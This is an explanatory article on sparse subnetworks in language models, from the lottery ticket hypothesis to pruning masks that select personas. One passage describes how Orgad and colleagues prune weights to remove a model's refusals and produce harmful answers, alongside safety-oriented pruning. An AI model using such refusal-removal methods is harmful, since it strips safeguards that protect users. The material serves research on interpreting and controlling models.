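# Sparse subnetworks in language models and their use for selecting behaviour without prompting

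## What is a subnetwork, and what does the lottery ticket hypothesis claim?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A subnetwork is what remains when a chosen part of those weights are set to zero. Engineers call this pruning, and have used it for decades to make trained networks smaller and reduce the computation they need. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin proposed that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could learn the same task by itself. Other researchers have since applied the idea to language models, and more recently have switched off parts of trained models to change their behaviour without adding anything to the prompt.

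### Weights, activations and masks

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums on, usually after a simple step such as replacing negative values with zero. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the numbers passed between layers, called activations, depend on the text. The model uses the last activations to compute a probability for each possible next token.

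The weights begin as random numbers. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model on a very large body of text, compares its predictions with the actual words, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Many such steps produce a pretrained model.

A mask contains a one or a zero for each weight. Multiplying each weight by its mask entry keeps the weights marked one and sets the rest to zero. If W is a layer's table of weights, M the mask, x the incoming activations and b a constant, the masked layer computes y = (W ⊙ M)x + b, where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Sparsity is the share of weights that the mask removes, so at 60% sparsity, 40% of the weights remain.

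Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs, A and B, with b equal to zero, and feed it the numbers 1, 2 and 3:

| | Weight on input 1 | Weight on input 2 | Weight on input 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer, A | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Full layer, B | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Smallest two weights removed, A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Smallest two weights removed, B | 0 | 1.2 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
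| Input 3 cut off, A | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Input 3 cut off, B | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.6 |

Each mask removes two of the six weights, a sparsity of 33%. Removing the two smallest weights barely changes the outputs. Removing the two weights from input 3 reverses which output is larger, even though the remaining weights are unchanged. If A and B were the scores of two candidate next words, the model would now output the other word.

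More familiar ways to change a model's behaviour include prompting, which puts an instruction or some examples into the text the model reads, and fine-tuning, which changes the weights by continuing the training on chosen examples or rewards. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *Persona Cartography*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes LoRA additions that shift a model's personality traits. Activation steering adds a vector (a list of numbers) associated with some trait to the activations while the model runs.

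### Train, prune, reset, retrain

By 2018, engineers could remove more than 90% of a trained network's weights without hurting its accuracy. But when they trained the pruned network from scratch, it learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. The lottery ticket hypothesis grew out of attempts to explain why this training did not find as good a solution, even though the network was evidently large enough to hold one.

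Frankle and Carbin attribute the trouble to the starting weights. They hypothesise that a dense network (one with nothing removed) with random starting weights θ₀ contains a subnetwork that, trained alone from its original starting weights, does at least as well as the full network in at most the same number of training steps. More exactly, suppose the full network reaches its lowest error on held-back examples at step j, with test accuracy a. Then there is a mask m, keeping far fewer weights than the full network has, such that training from m ⊙ θ₀ reaches its own lowest error on those examples at step j′ ≤ j, with test accuracy a′ ≥ a. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket because its random starting weights happen to make it train well.

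To find one, they proceeded as follows:

1. Give the network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Set the weights that are now smallest in absolute size to zero, and record in a mask which ones these are.
4. Put the surviving weights back to the values they had in the copy.

Training the resulting subnetwork, with the removed weights held at zero, tests whether it is a winning ticket. One cycle can be enough, but repeating it finds smaller winning tickets. In the simplest experiment, each cycle removed about a fifth of the remaining weights, so seven cycles left about 21% of the original weights. The search does not save computation, because it begins by training the full network and may go on to train it 15 times or more.

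That experiment used LeNet, a network of 266,000 weights, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights left, the subnetwork reached its lowest error on held-back data 38% earlier than the full network. Accuracy peaked at a little over 0.3 percentage points above the full network's when 13.5% of the weights were left, and didn't fall back to the full network's level until only 3.6% were left.

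A winning ticket depends on its starting weights as well as its pattern of connections. Frankle and Carbin tested this by keeping the mask and drawing new random weights. With 21% of the weights remaining, the original ticket reached its lowest error 2.51 times faster than the redrawn version and was half a percentage point more accurate. They also tested whether the ticket does well because its weights start close to their final values, and found that those weights moved further during training than the other weights did.

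How much the starting values matter depends on how many weights are pruned. Liu and colleagues removed up to 80% of the weights of a larger image network, VGG-19, drew new random values for the rest, and still matched the original accuracy. Frankle and Carbin got the same result at that level, but at higher sparsity the redrawn networks did much worse. Later work mostly supports the view that a mask depends on its original starting values. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, found that a ticket's mask does not carry over to new random starting weights, though rearranging its entries to suit the new network helps a good deal. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, also identify a ticket with a mask plus its initial values, but they studied networks small enough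 to inspect directly and make no claims about large ones.

The original method had trouble with larger networks. The 2018 experiments covered only small image tasks, and the deeper networks already needed a special training schedule. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tried the method on ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier. After resetting to the starting weights, the subnetwork reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points short of the full network and barely above the 73.1% of a randomly chosen subnetwork. Rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead, did work. Frankle and colleagues explain this in terms of stability. They trained two copies of a subnetwork on the same data in different orders, then blended their weights. If the blends do no worse than the copies, both runs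 have settled in the same region of solutions. Only subnetworks that passed this test reached full accuracy, and while small networks can pass it from the start, larger ones pass only after some training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) still listed an efficient way to find good tickets near the start of training as an open problem, and proposed a new search method to address it.

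### From image networks to BERT

In 2020, Chen, Frankle and colleagues applied the ticket procedure to the language model BERT in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*. BERT, whose smaller version has 110 million weights, learned by predicting words hidden from a text. Users would add a small output layer to the pretrained model and fine-tune the whole for a particular task. The researchers made one substantive change to the procedure, using the pretrained weights as the starting weights. They fine-tuned BERT on a task, removed the smallest 10% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their pretrained values, and repeated.

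This produced winning tickets on every task they tried, at sparsities from 40% to 90%, and without the rewinding that large image networks had needed. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, a subnetwork with 70% of its weights removed scored 82.6% after fine-tuning, against 82.4% for the whole of BERT. A random mask of the same sparsity scored 67.5%, and the chosen mask applied to random weights scored 61.0%, so both the choice of weights and their pretrained values mattered a lot. Most masks worked well only on the task they were found on, but a mask found with BERT's own pretraining task did as well at 70% sparsity on each of the other tasks as the mask made for that task.

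*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) makes it hard to argue that such a mask shows which parts of BERT hold a skill. Prasanna's group pruned single weights, as Chen's group had, but also whole components: attention heads, which relate the words of a text to each other, and the blocks of ordinary layers between them. Their "good" subnetworks kept at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. They then built "bad" subnetworks of the same size, mostly from what pruning had discarded, and fine-tuned those from the pretrained weights as well.

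When the subnetworks were made of whole components, the bad ones averaged 0.67 over nine tasks, about the same as an older kind of language model (0.68) and well above the 0.42 from always guessing the most common answer. Bad subnetworks made of single weights did much worse, at 0.51. When Prasanna and colleagues repeated the search with a different random start for the output layer, different heads survived in the good subnetworks. Agreement between runs was only 0.15 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They concluded that most of BERT's pretrained weights are potentially useful in fine-tuning. At least for whole components, then, a subnetwork can train well without being the only part of the model that has the ability.

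Both BERT studies tested their tickets after further training. Pruning without retraining became more prominent as models grew. *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models* (2023) reports that one can delete the smallest weights of large pretrained models in a single step, without retraining, up to a sharp threshold, beyond which performance falls much faster. The same pattern appeared in Vicuna-7B, a chat model with about seven billion weights.

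### Three claims under one name

Researchers now attach the lottery vocabulary to at least three claims, and evidence for one of them easily passes for evidence for another.

Frankle and Carbin originally claimed that a subnetwork can match the full network when trained alone from the right starting weights. The BERT tickets are also trained, but they start from pretrained weights instead of random ones.

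A stronger claim is that some subnetworks can perform a task without any training of their weights. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) showed that a well-chosen mask can raise a random network's accuracy on handwritten digits far above chance, and such subnetworks are now called "strong lottery tickets". Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets, by contrast, had to be trained, and their weights changed substantially during training. LessWrong's entry on the *Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* confuses the two when it describes winning tickets as subnetworks that already approximate the final behaviour at initialisation.

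Then there is the claim about behaviour: that a pretrained model contains subnetworks which, run as they are, show a particular trait or way of answering. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, make it for personality, and they call their masked models "winning tickets" that coexist in one network. By the 2018 definition these are not winning tickets, because no training follows the masking. (The word has stretched in other directions as well: Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, use it for a random 1% of weights that they train while the remaining 99% keep their pretrained values, so that nothing leaves the network.)

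Selecting behaviour without a prompt depends on the claim that a pretrained model already contains subnetworks that behave differently without further training, which does not follow from the claim about trainability. A winning ticket is judged by its score after training, not by what it could do beforehand. In the BERT experiments, the subnetwork usually could not have done a new task before training, because each task added an output layer with random weights. A winning ticket also has to match the full network with fewer weights, whereas a mask that selects a personality has to change the model's answers while preserving its command of language. The LeNet and BERT results therefore do not show that such a mask exists. Testing for one requires masking a pretrained model, leaving the remaining weights unchanged, and measuring its answers.

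## How is a subnetwork for a particular behaviour found?

Researchers find such a mask by scoring each weight or neuron on a calibration set, a small collection of example texts, and using the ranking to decide which to keep. There are too many masks to try them all. A single row of 4,096 weights has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible masks at 60% sparsity, and a model with seven billion weights has over a million rows. A score can measure how much signal a weight carries on certain texts or how much it helps the model produce certain answers, and these two kinds of score can rank the same weights differently.

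### Scoring weights by the activations they receive

The simplest method comes from work on compression. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted to remove half of a language model's weights without retraining it. Deleting the smallest weights worked badly, raising LLaMA-7B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 5.68 to 17.29.

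Size is a poor guide because a weight contributes to the output only in proportion to the activation it receives. In models with more than about six billion weights, a few activations are roughly 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of those inputs can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. The method of Sun and colleagues, called Wanda, allows for this:

1. Run the calibration texts through the model and record how large each of a layer's inputs tends to be. Call this aⱼ for input j.
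2. Score the weight from input j to output i as sᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| · aⱼ.
3. In each row, meaning all the weights that feed one output, keep the K weights with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. With n weights in the row and a sparsity of ρ, K is (1 − ρ)n, rounded down.
4. Recompute the activations with the pruned layer in place and go on to the next layer.

This brought the perplexity of LLaMA-7B with half its weights removed down to 7.26. Ranking the weights within each row worked slightly better than ranking them across a whole layer, which gave 7.95. The method also needs very little text. Sun and colleagues normally used 128 passages from the web, but a single passage gave 7.66.

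Ye and colleagues adapted this method to select behaviour by changing the calibration texts. For each persona, they use 128 typical sentences to compute a separate mask over the attention layers and the feed-forward layers that alternate with them. They define aⱼ as the mean absolute activation. Sun and colleagues used the square root of the summed squares, which they found tended to work better than a plain sum.

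Take a row with four weights, of which two may stay:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Mean activation, persona A | 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Score, persona A | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Mean activation, persona B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Score, persona B | 0.25 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Persona A's mask keeps weights 1 and 3, and persona B's keeps weights 2 and 3. Ranking by size alone would have kept weights 2 and 3 for both. If all four inputs are 1, the full row outputs 0.5 − 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.1 = −0.4, while A's mask outputs 1.5 and B's outputs −1.0.

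When the input is persona A's mean activations, the full row outputs 2.4, the row with A's mask outputs 3.0, and the row with B's mask outputs 0.2. When the input is B's mean activations, the full row outputs −1.35, the row with B's mask outputs −1.8, and the row with A's mask outputs 1.45. Each mask roughly preserves the full row's output for its own persona and distorts it for the other, as one would expect from a compression method.

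Ye and colleagues define the ideal mask as the one that makes persona-like answers most probable, but their score does not include that probability. They assume that the weights which carry the most signal on persona A's texts will also push the model towards persona A's answers when the prompt is neutral. That may well be true, but the only way to check is to examine the masked model's answers.

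### Allowing for correlated inputs

Wanda's scores ignore the fact that the remaining weights can often be adjusted to compensate for a deleted one. If two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, one can delete the weight on the first, enlarge the weight on the second, and barely change the output. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023), an earlier pruning method, uses this kind of compensation. It looks for a mask M and adjusted weights Ŵ that minimise ‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖², the squared change in a layer's outputs on the calibration inputs X.

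Let H = XXᵀ, a table that gives, for each pair of inputs, the sum of their products over all the calibration tokens. Suppose one removes weight wₘ and adjusts the other weights in its row as well as possible. The error that remains is

εₘ = wₘ² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ

and the best adjustment adds −(wₘ / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ) times column m of H⁻¹ to the row. For example, let a row have two inputs, with ones on the diagonal of H and 0.9 off it. Removing a weight of 1 without any adjustment causes an error of 1. The formula raises the other weight by 0.9, which cuts the error to 0.19.

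The algorithm moves through the columns of a layer from left to right. In each block of 128 columns, it marks the weights whose removal would cause the least error, then deletes them column by column, adjusting the weights in the columns to the right after each deletion. *SpenseGPT* (2026) explains that this order lets all rows share the same inverse matrices while each row keeps its own mask. Frantar and Alistarh pruned a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on one graphics processor (GPU). At 50% sparsity, the model's perplexity on a standard test was no worse than before.

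The surviving weights change, so the result is not strictly a subnetwork of the original model. Ye and colleagues use a simpler second-order variant. They keep only the diagonal of H and apply the resulting masks to the original weights.

Sun and colleagues had worked out that with only the diagonal, and without the small constant that stabilises the inversion, the error becomes (|wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖)², where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of input j's summed squares. This is the square of the Wanda score, so both give the same ranking. In theory, therefore, the two variants in the persona experiments differ only in details such as that constant, the measure of activation size and the division into blocks.

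Leaving the remaining weights unadjusted does little harm at moderate sparsity. When Sun and colleagues added the adjustment to Wanda on LLaMA-7B, it made no difference with half the weights removed. At 70% sparsity, it lowered perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7, still far above the unpruned model's 5.68. A mask alone can evidently seriously damage a model's command of language at that level, and Ye and colleagues tried masks at up to 80%.

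### Contrasting two opposed behaviours

Two masks made separately can overlap heavily, because much of what a model computes is the same whichever persona's texts it reads. For opposed behaviours, such as seeking power and rejecting it, Ye and colleagues therefore score the difference between the two sets of activations:

s = |w| · φ( (μ₊ − μ₋) / (√(v₊ + v₋) + ε) )

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the input's mean activations on the two personas' texts, v₊ and v₋ are the variances, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the spread gives less weight to inputs whose activations vary a lot within a persona's texts. The function φ makes the score non-negative. It can be ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

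If every variance in the row of four weights is 0.5, the denominator is 1. With ReLU, persona A's scores are then 1.75, 0, 0 and 0. For persona B, the difference is reversed and the scores are 0, 2.2, 0.2 and 0. Weight 3, which both masks kept before, now has a positive score only for B. Persona A has only one positive score, so the second weight in its mask has to be chosen from three that are tied at 0. Softplus avoids such ties by giving a small positive score even to inputs where the difference is negative.

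A second version starts from the earlier persona scores. For each persona, it divides each weight's score by the total for its row to get that weight's share. It then takes the absolute difference between the two shares and assigns each weight to the persona with the larger share.

Ye and colleagues choose the weights for the "seek" persona's mask first, then exclude them from the "reject" persona's mask so that the two don't overlap. This is possible only if each mask keeps at most half of the weights in every row. At 40% sparsity each mask keeps 60%, so Ye and colleagues accept some overlap.

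Contrastive scoring ranks last any input that is equally active for both personas, which is a danger because the model may need some of these inputs for grammar or for following the question. Input 4, for example, has the same mean activation for both personas, so with ReLU it scores zero however large its weight.

### Using the gradient of the loss

None of the scores so far takes account of what the model goes on to answer. A gradient does. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, start from example prompts with responses that show the behaviour they want to remove. The loss on such an example is L = −log p(response | prompt), which is high when the model finds the response unlikely. Each weight gets the score

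I(w) = w · ∂L/∂w

averaged over the examples. The gradient ∂L/∂w says how fast the loss rises as w rises. Setting w to zero changes it by −w, and so changes the loss by about −w · ∂L/∂w, which is −I(w). A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the response less likely. With a gradient of +0.2 the same weight scores 0.1, and removing it would make the response more likely.

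To a first approximation, a negative score therefore indicates that a weight supports the behaviour. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly and that each weight is removed on its own, so it misses the combined effects of removing thousands of weights together.

Many weights that support harmful answers also support ordinary ones. Orgad and colleagues handle this with a second set of examples:

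1. Have a copy of the model that no longer refuses answer 412 harmful requests. Score all weights on these answers and take the fraction q with the most negative scores.
2. Score all weights on 412 harmless instructions and their answers, and take the fraction p with the largest scores in absolute value.
3. Set to zero the weights that are in the first group and not in the second.

The sign matters in the first step because removing weights with positive scores would make harmful answers more likely. Orgad and colleagues do this when they want a model that stops refusing. In the second step they ignore the sign because they want to protect any weight that strongly influences ordinary answers, and because they consider the sign more sensitive to noise.

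They choose p and q on held-out data. Among settings that bring a harmfulness score below 0.1, they take the one that best preserves accuracy on trivia questions. If no setting scores that low, they take the least harmful one that loses at most a tenth of that accuracy.

The resulting masks remove only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, but this sharply reduces harmful answers. The remaining subnetwork is nearly the whole model, whereas a persona mask at 60% sparsity removes most of the weights. According to Orgad and colleagues, the removal shows that the behaviour needs the deleted weights, but those weights do not produce it by themselves, and a model reduced to them alone collapses.

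Computing gradients takes extra memory because the computer has to store activations from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. *Persona-Pruner* (Kim, Tack and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to learn its masks, described below, while *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids them. The latter samples a model's own answers, sorts them into safe and unsafe with a classifier, and computes Wanda scores on each set. It counts only the response tokens, on the grounds that unsafe behaviour arises while the model is writing. The removal score is the unsafe score divided by the safe score.

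Both the numerator and the denominator contain |w|, so the size of the weight almost cancels out. This leaves the ratio of the two activations, so all the weights applied to the same input get nearly the same score. As a result, the method comes close to removing whole inputs to a layer.

Si and colleagues remove weights gradually. At each step they find the component, such as one layer's output matrix, whose top tenth of weights has the highest combined score, and delete that tenth. They rescore the model after each deletion and stop once they have removed 3% of the weights. A slower version follows several sequences of deletions at once and keeps those that leave safe answers likely and unsafe ones unlikely. The faster version took 455 seconds on a seven-billion-weight model.

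### Learning the mask

The remaining approach trains the mask itself. Kim and colleagues mask neurons in the feed-forward layers. Such a layer first expands its input x into a longer list of numbers, one per neuron, and then shrinks the list again. With the mask m in place, it computes

(σ(x W_in) ⊙ m) W_out

where W_in and W_out are the two tables of weights and σ is the simple step in between. A zero in m silences one neuron.

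Each neuron gets a trainable score z, while the model's own weights stay frozen. In the forward pass, the k neurons with the highest scores in a layer have m = 1 and the others have m = 0. A tiny change in a score almost never changes which neurons are in the top k, so the true gradient is zero nearly everywhere and training would normally stall. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues use a standard method called the straight-through estimator, which treats m as equal to z in the backward pass and passes the gradient for m directly to the score.

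Suppose three neurons have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and the mask keeps the two with the highest scores. The first two stay. If the gradients are 0, +0.1 and −0.3, the negative value means that more of the third neuron would lower the loss. A step of size 1 against the gradient changes the scores to 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, so the third neuron replaces the second. A silenced neuron can return because its activation is still calculated, so the effect of switching it on can be estimated.

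The gradient used to learn the mask is closely related to the signed gradient score. Scaling a neuron by its mask value m has the same effect as scaling all its outgoing weights by m, so when m = 1, the gradient for m is the sum of w · ∂L/∂w over those weights. Orgad and colleagues compute their scores once, on the intact model, while Kim and colleagues recompute the gradient thousands of times as the mask changes. Kim and colleagues' final choice of neurons therefore reflects how the neurons work in combination.

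This method needs a large training set. For each persona, Kim and colleagues run a collection of general instructions with the persona's description and with other descriptions, and keep the 40% of instructions where the activations differ most. A 70-billion-weight model then rewrites the answers in the persona's voice. Training adjusts the scores to make the rewritten answers more likely, using three passes over 20,000 examples on one H100 GPU. In their tests, two smoother substitutes for the straight-through estimator did somewhat worse.

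The persona's description stays in the prompt during training and testing. This mask therefore produces a smaller model that can play the character described in the prompt, but it does not replace the prompt.

### Applying and switching masks

Once the masks exist, Ye and colleagues keep one copy of the weights and apply the chosen persona's mask M while the model runs. They switch personas by loading a different M.

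They also describe a soft version, in which the removed weights keep a fraction γ of their value, between 0 and 1. The mask becomes M + γ(1 − M). In the example row with all inputs at 1, persona A's mask gives 1.5 when γ = 0. When γ = 0.5, it gives 0.5 − 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.05 = 0.55, halfway to the full row's −0.4. The output of a single row changes linearly with γ, but the output of a whole model need not, because each layer feeds the next through nonlinear steps.

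Masks take less storage than models, but they can still be large. A mask over individual weights needs one bit per weight, while the weights themselves commonly take 16 bits each. For a model with 13 billion weights, each persona's mask takes about 1.6 gigabytes. A mask over neurons is far smaller, and a removal as sparse as Orgad's can be stored as a list of positions.

Personas can share one copy of the weights only if those weights stay the same. SparseGPT adjusts them, and Kim and colleagues optionally train the pruned model further. In either case, each persona needs its own copy.

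### Why scattered zeros save little time

Setting 60% of a model's weights to zero in scattered positions, which engineers call unstructured pruning, does not reduce computation by 60% on ordinary hardware. GPUs are fast because they multiply large regular blocks of numbers at once, and multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. Skipping the zeros would require a record of where they are, and looking up scattered positions also takes time. Ye and colleagues list lower running costs among the benefits of their masks, but with scattered zeros that benefit depends on special hardware or software.

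Measurements by Si and colleagues are weak evidence for this account. Their model's running time fell from 70.4 to 69.9 milliseconds after pruning, but removing only 3% of the weights could have saved at most about 2 milliseconds.

Some NVIDIA chips support a compromise called 2:4 sparsity, in which at most two of every four neighbouring weights can be nonzero. The regular pattern lets the chip skip the zeros. Sun and colleagues found that this format made matrix multiplication about 1.6 times faster and a full run of LLaMA-7B 1.24 times faster. However, the restriction reduces accuracy. In their tests, perplexity at 50% sparsity rose from 7.26 to 11.53 when the zeros had to follow the pattern.

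Structured pruning removes whole units. Deleting a feed-forward neuron removes one column of W_in and one row of W_out. Both tables become smaller, with no zeros to skip, so any GPU can multiply them faster. Kim and colleagues removed a quarter of the feed-forward neurons from a model, which cut its weights from 3.21 billion to 2.68 billion and the operations needed to read a prompt by 18%. The saving is below 25% because the attention layers and the vocabulary tables stay whole.

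Deleting the neurons outside a persona's subnetwork makes the model faster, but each persona then needs its own smaller model. Masking those neurons while keeping the full model in memory allows quick switching between personas, but does not reduce computation.

### What each method needs

| Method | Examples | Gradients | Training | What the mask removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-weighted, Ye and colleagues | 128 sentences for each persona | No | No | Single weights, 20–80% |
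| Second-order with adjustment, Frantar and Alistarh | 128 passages of general text | No, but inverts a matrix for each layer | No, but changes the remaining weights | Single weights, often 50–60% |
| Contrastive, Ye and colleagues | Texts for both personas | No | No | Single weights, with separate masks for the two personas |
| Signed gradient, Orgad and colleagues | 412 target and 412 harmless examples, plus held-out data | Yes, on the intact model | No | Single weights, about 0.001% or less |
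| Ratio of activations, Si and colleagues | 32 groups each of safe and unsafe answers | No | No, but searches step by step | Single weights, about 3% |
| Learned mask, Kim and colleagues | 20,000 for each persona | Yes, at every step | Yes, of the scores only | Whole neurons, 25% or 50% of those in the feed-forward layers |

Preparing the examples can take extra work. To collect harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues first had to disable the model's refusals with a round of scoring and pruning. Kim and colleagues used a much larger model to write their training answers, although the method still worked fairly well when the small model rewrote them itself. Wanda's scoring step takes little compute by comparison. Excluding the time needed to run the texts through the model, Sun and colleagues computed the scores for LLaMA-7B in about half a second, compared with more than three minutes for SparseGPT.

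## Can a mask alone give a model a chosen personality?

Ye and colleagues tested whether a mask alone can give a model a chosen personality. They masked three pretrained models (Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B) without changing the surviving weights, and compared the results with prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning. The masks changed the models' answers, in some tests by a lot, but it is less clear how much of the change comes from the chosen persona and how much from removing most of a model's weights.

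The experiments used three sets of questions. The first is a Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire. The second, called AI Persona, covers power-seeking, wealth-seeking and hallucination (stating invented things as fact). The third, RoleAgentBench, takes scripted dialogue from stories such as *Friends* and *Harry Potter* and has the model pick the line that fits a character.

### Switching between Myers-Briggs types

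The Myers-Briggs questionnaire sorts people into 16 types by four either-or preferences: introversion or extraversion (I/E), intuition or sensing (N/S), feeling or thinking (F/T), and perceiving or judging (P/J). Four letters name a type, so an INFP is introverted, intuitive, feeling and perceiving. Ye and colleagues made a mask for each type from texts typical of it, gave the masked model the questionnaire, and subtracted the score for one side of each pair from the score for the other. A positive number means that the model leaned towards the first letter:

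| Margin | No mask | INFP mask | ENFJ mask | ESFJ mask | INTP mask | INTJ mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I − E | −2 | +9 | −3 | −4 | +5 | +3 |
| N − S | +4 | +5 | +1 | −6 | +7 | +3 |
| F − T | +1 | +7 | +9 | +2 | −7 | −7 |
| P − J | −3 | +5 | −4 | −6 | +2 | −12 |

All 20 margins for the masked models have the right sign. The unmasked model already tests as an ENFJ, so the ENFJ mask only had to preserve that type, while the others had to reverse between one and three preferences. The ENFJ mask cut the margin for intuition from 4 to 1, and the INTJ mask cut it from 4 to 3, so Ye and colleagues are not quite right that the masks consistently strengthen the expected preference.

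These are five of the 16 types, and not all of the others switched as successfully. With the Wanda score, the share of successful switches on Llama-2-13B peaked at 68.75% with 40% sparsity and fell to 43.75% with 60% sparsity. With the second-order variant, the share peaked at 75% with 60% sparsity and was slightly lower with 80% sparsity. These three percentages are all multiples of one sixteenth, so they presumably represent 11, 7 and 12 of the 16 types.

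Even 7 out of 16 is good evidence that the masks carry information about the target type. If the masks had no effect, the model would come out as ENFJ every time and score 1 out of 16. Masks that produced a random type would also score 1 on average, and rarely more than 3.

The ranking of the two methods is much less certain. In theory they order the weights in nearly the same way, and Ye and colleagues ran every experiment with a single random seed. If the methods were equally good, chance would still produce a gap as large as 7 against 12 about one time in seven.

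In the failures, the model tended to slip into a neighbouring type on the two trait pairs whose masks differ least. Ye and colleagues found that the masks for opposed traits differ by 1.34% for introversion and extraversion, 1.08% for feeling and thinking, 0.76% for judging and perceiving, and 0.75% for intuition and sensing. When they lowered the sparsity of the feed-forward layers to 30%, the last two figures rose to 0.89% and 0.91%, and the number of successes with Wanda rose from 7 to 9.

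These percentages appear to be shares of all the positions in a mask. If so, the masks for opposed traits agree on about 99% of the weights. The remaining roughly 1% is 100 to 170 million weights in Llama-2-13B, far more than the 40,000 to 80,000 that Orgad and colleagues removed to reduce harmful answers. Any difference between the answers produced with an introvert mask and an extravert mask must come from the weights on which the two masks differ.

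Nearly all of the pruning is therefore the same for every type, and most of its effect is too. Ye and colleagues compared the models' activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In layer 25 of 40, the INFJ and INFP models had a similarity of 0.97 to each other but only 0.44 to the unmasked model. In layer 39, the figures were 0.99 and 0.83. Removing 60% of the weights changed the activations much more than the choice between these two types did.

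A comparison between a masked model and the full model needs a control, such as a random mask of the same sparsity or a mask made from ordinary text. Ye and colleagues report neither. The lack of a control matters least for the Myers-Briggs results, because they compare persona masks with each other.

Masks for other personas differ far more. Ye and colleagues compared masks for power-seeking and wealth-seeking, which they chose as an example of two related personas. The Jaccard overlap (the number of weights both masks keep, divided by the number at least one keeps) was 0.40 with Wanda and 0.16 to 0.24 with the other methods. Two masks that each keep 40% of the weights and differ in 1.34% of positions would have an overlap of 0.97. It is odd that masks for related personas are much less similar than masks for opposed ones. Perhaps the texts used to make the Myers-Briggs masks were more alike.

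### Mixing masks and restoring layers

Ye and colleagues also tried to blend personalities. They combined the largest 70% of the weights in an introversion subnetwork with the largest 30% of those in a thinking subnetwork:

| | I / E | S / N | T / F | P / J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked model | 5 / 9 | 5 / 15 | 8 / 12 | 9 / 10 |
| Mixed mask | 8 / 6 | 7 / 13 | 10 / 10 | 9 / 10 |

The mixture of masks made the model more introverted and more inclined to thinking, and the paper concludes that it shifts those two traits while keeping the others close to the original. But the sensing score rose by 2 points and the intuition score fell by 2, as much as the thinking and feeling scores changed, even though the mixture contained no sensing mask. Either the mixture is less specific than the paper suggests, or a 2-point change is within the questionnaire's noise, in which case the shift towards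 thinking is too.

Their other test looks for the places where a mask has its effect. They applied the INFP mask to Llama-3-8B, which is an ENFJ without it, and then restored the missing weights in one table of weights at a time:

| Preference | Full INFP mask | Attention table in layer 0 restored | Feed-forward table in layer 3 restored | Feed-forward table in layer 25 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
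| I / E | 12 / 2 | 11 / 3 | 9 / 5 | 10 / 4 |
| S / N | 4 / 16 | 5 / 15 | 8 / 12 | 5 / 15 |
| T / F | 3 / 17 | 3 / 17 | 9 / 11 | 4 / 16 |
| P / J | 15 / 4 | 17 / 2 | 6 / 13 | 9 / 10 |

Restoring the attention table changed little, while restoring either feed-forward table switched the model's answers from perceiving back to judging. Ye and colleagues infer that removing the masked weights from the feed-forward tables is causally necessary for the INFP answers, and that the subnetwork is a real computational pathway, not just a statistical association. They acknowledge that restoring any single layer does not bring back the whole ENFJ personality, which they attribute to the persona being spread over many layers.

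The intervention shows that the mask's effect on the answers depends on what it removes in layer 3. It is weaker evidence of a pathway for the INFP personality. Restoring layer 3 also moved the model 6 points from feeling towards thinking, though INFP and ENFJ are both feeling types. And any heavily pruned model might change its answers when one early layer is restored, since every later layer then receives different inputs. Repeating the test with a random mask would show how much of the change is specific to this persona.

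### Power, wealth and hallucination

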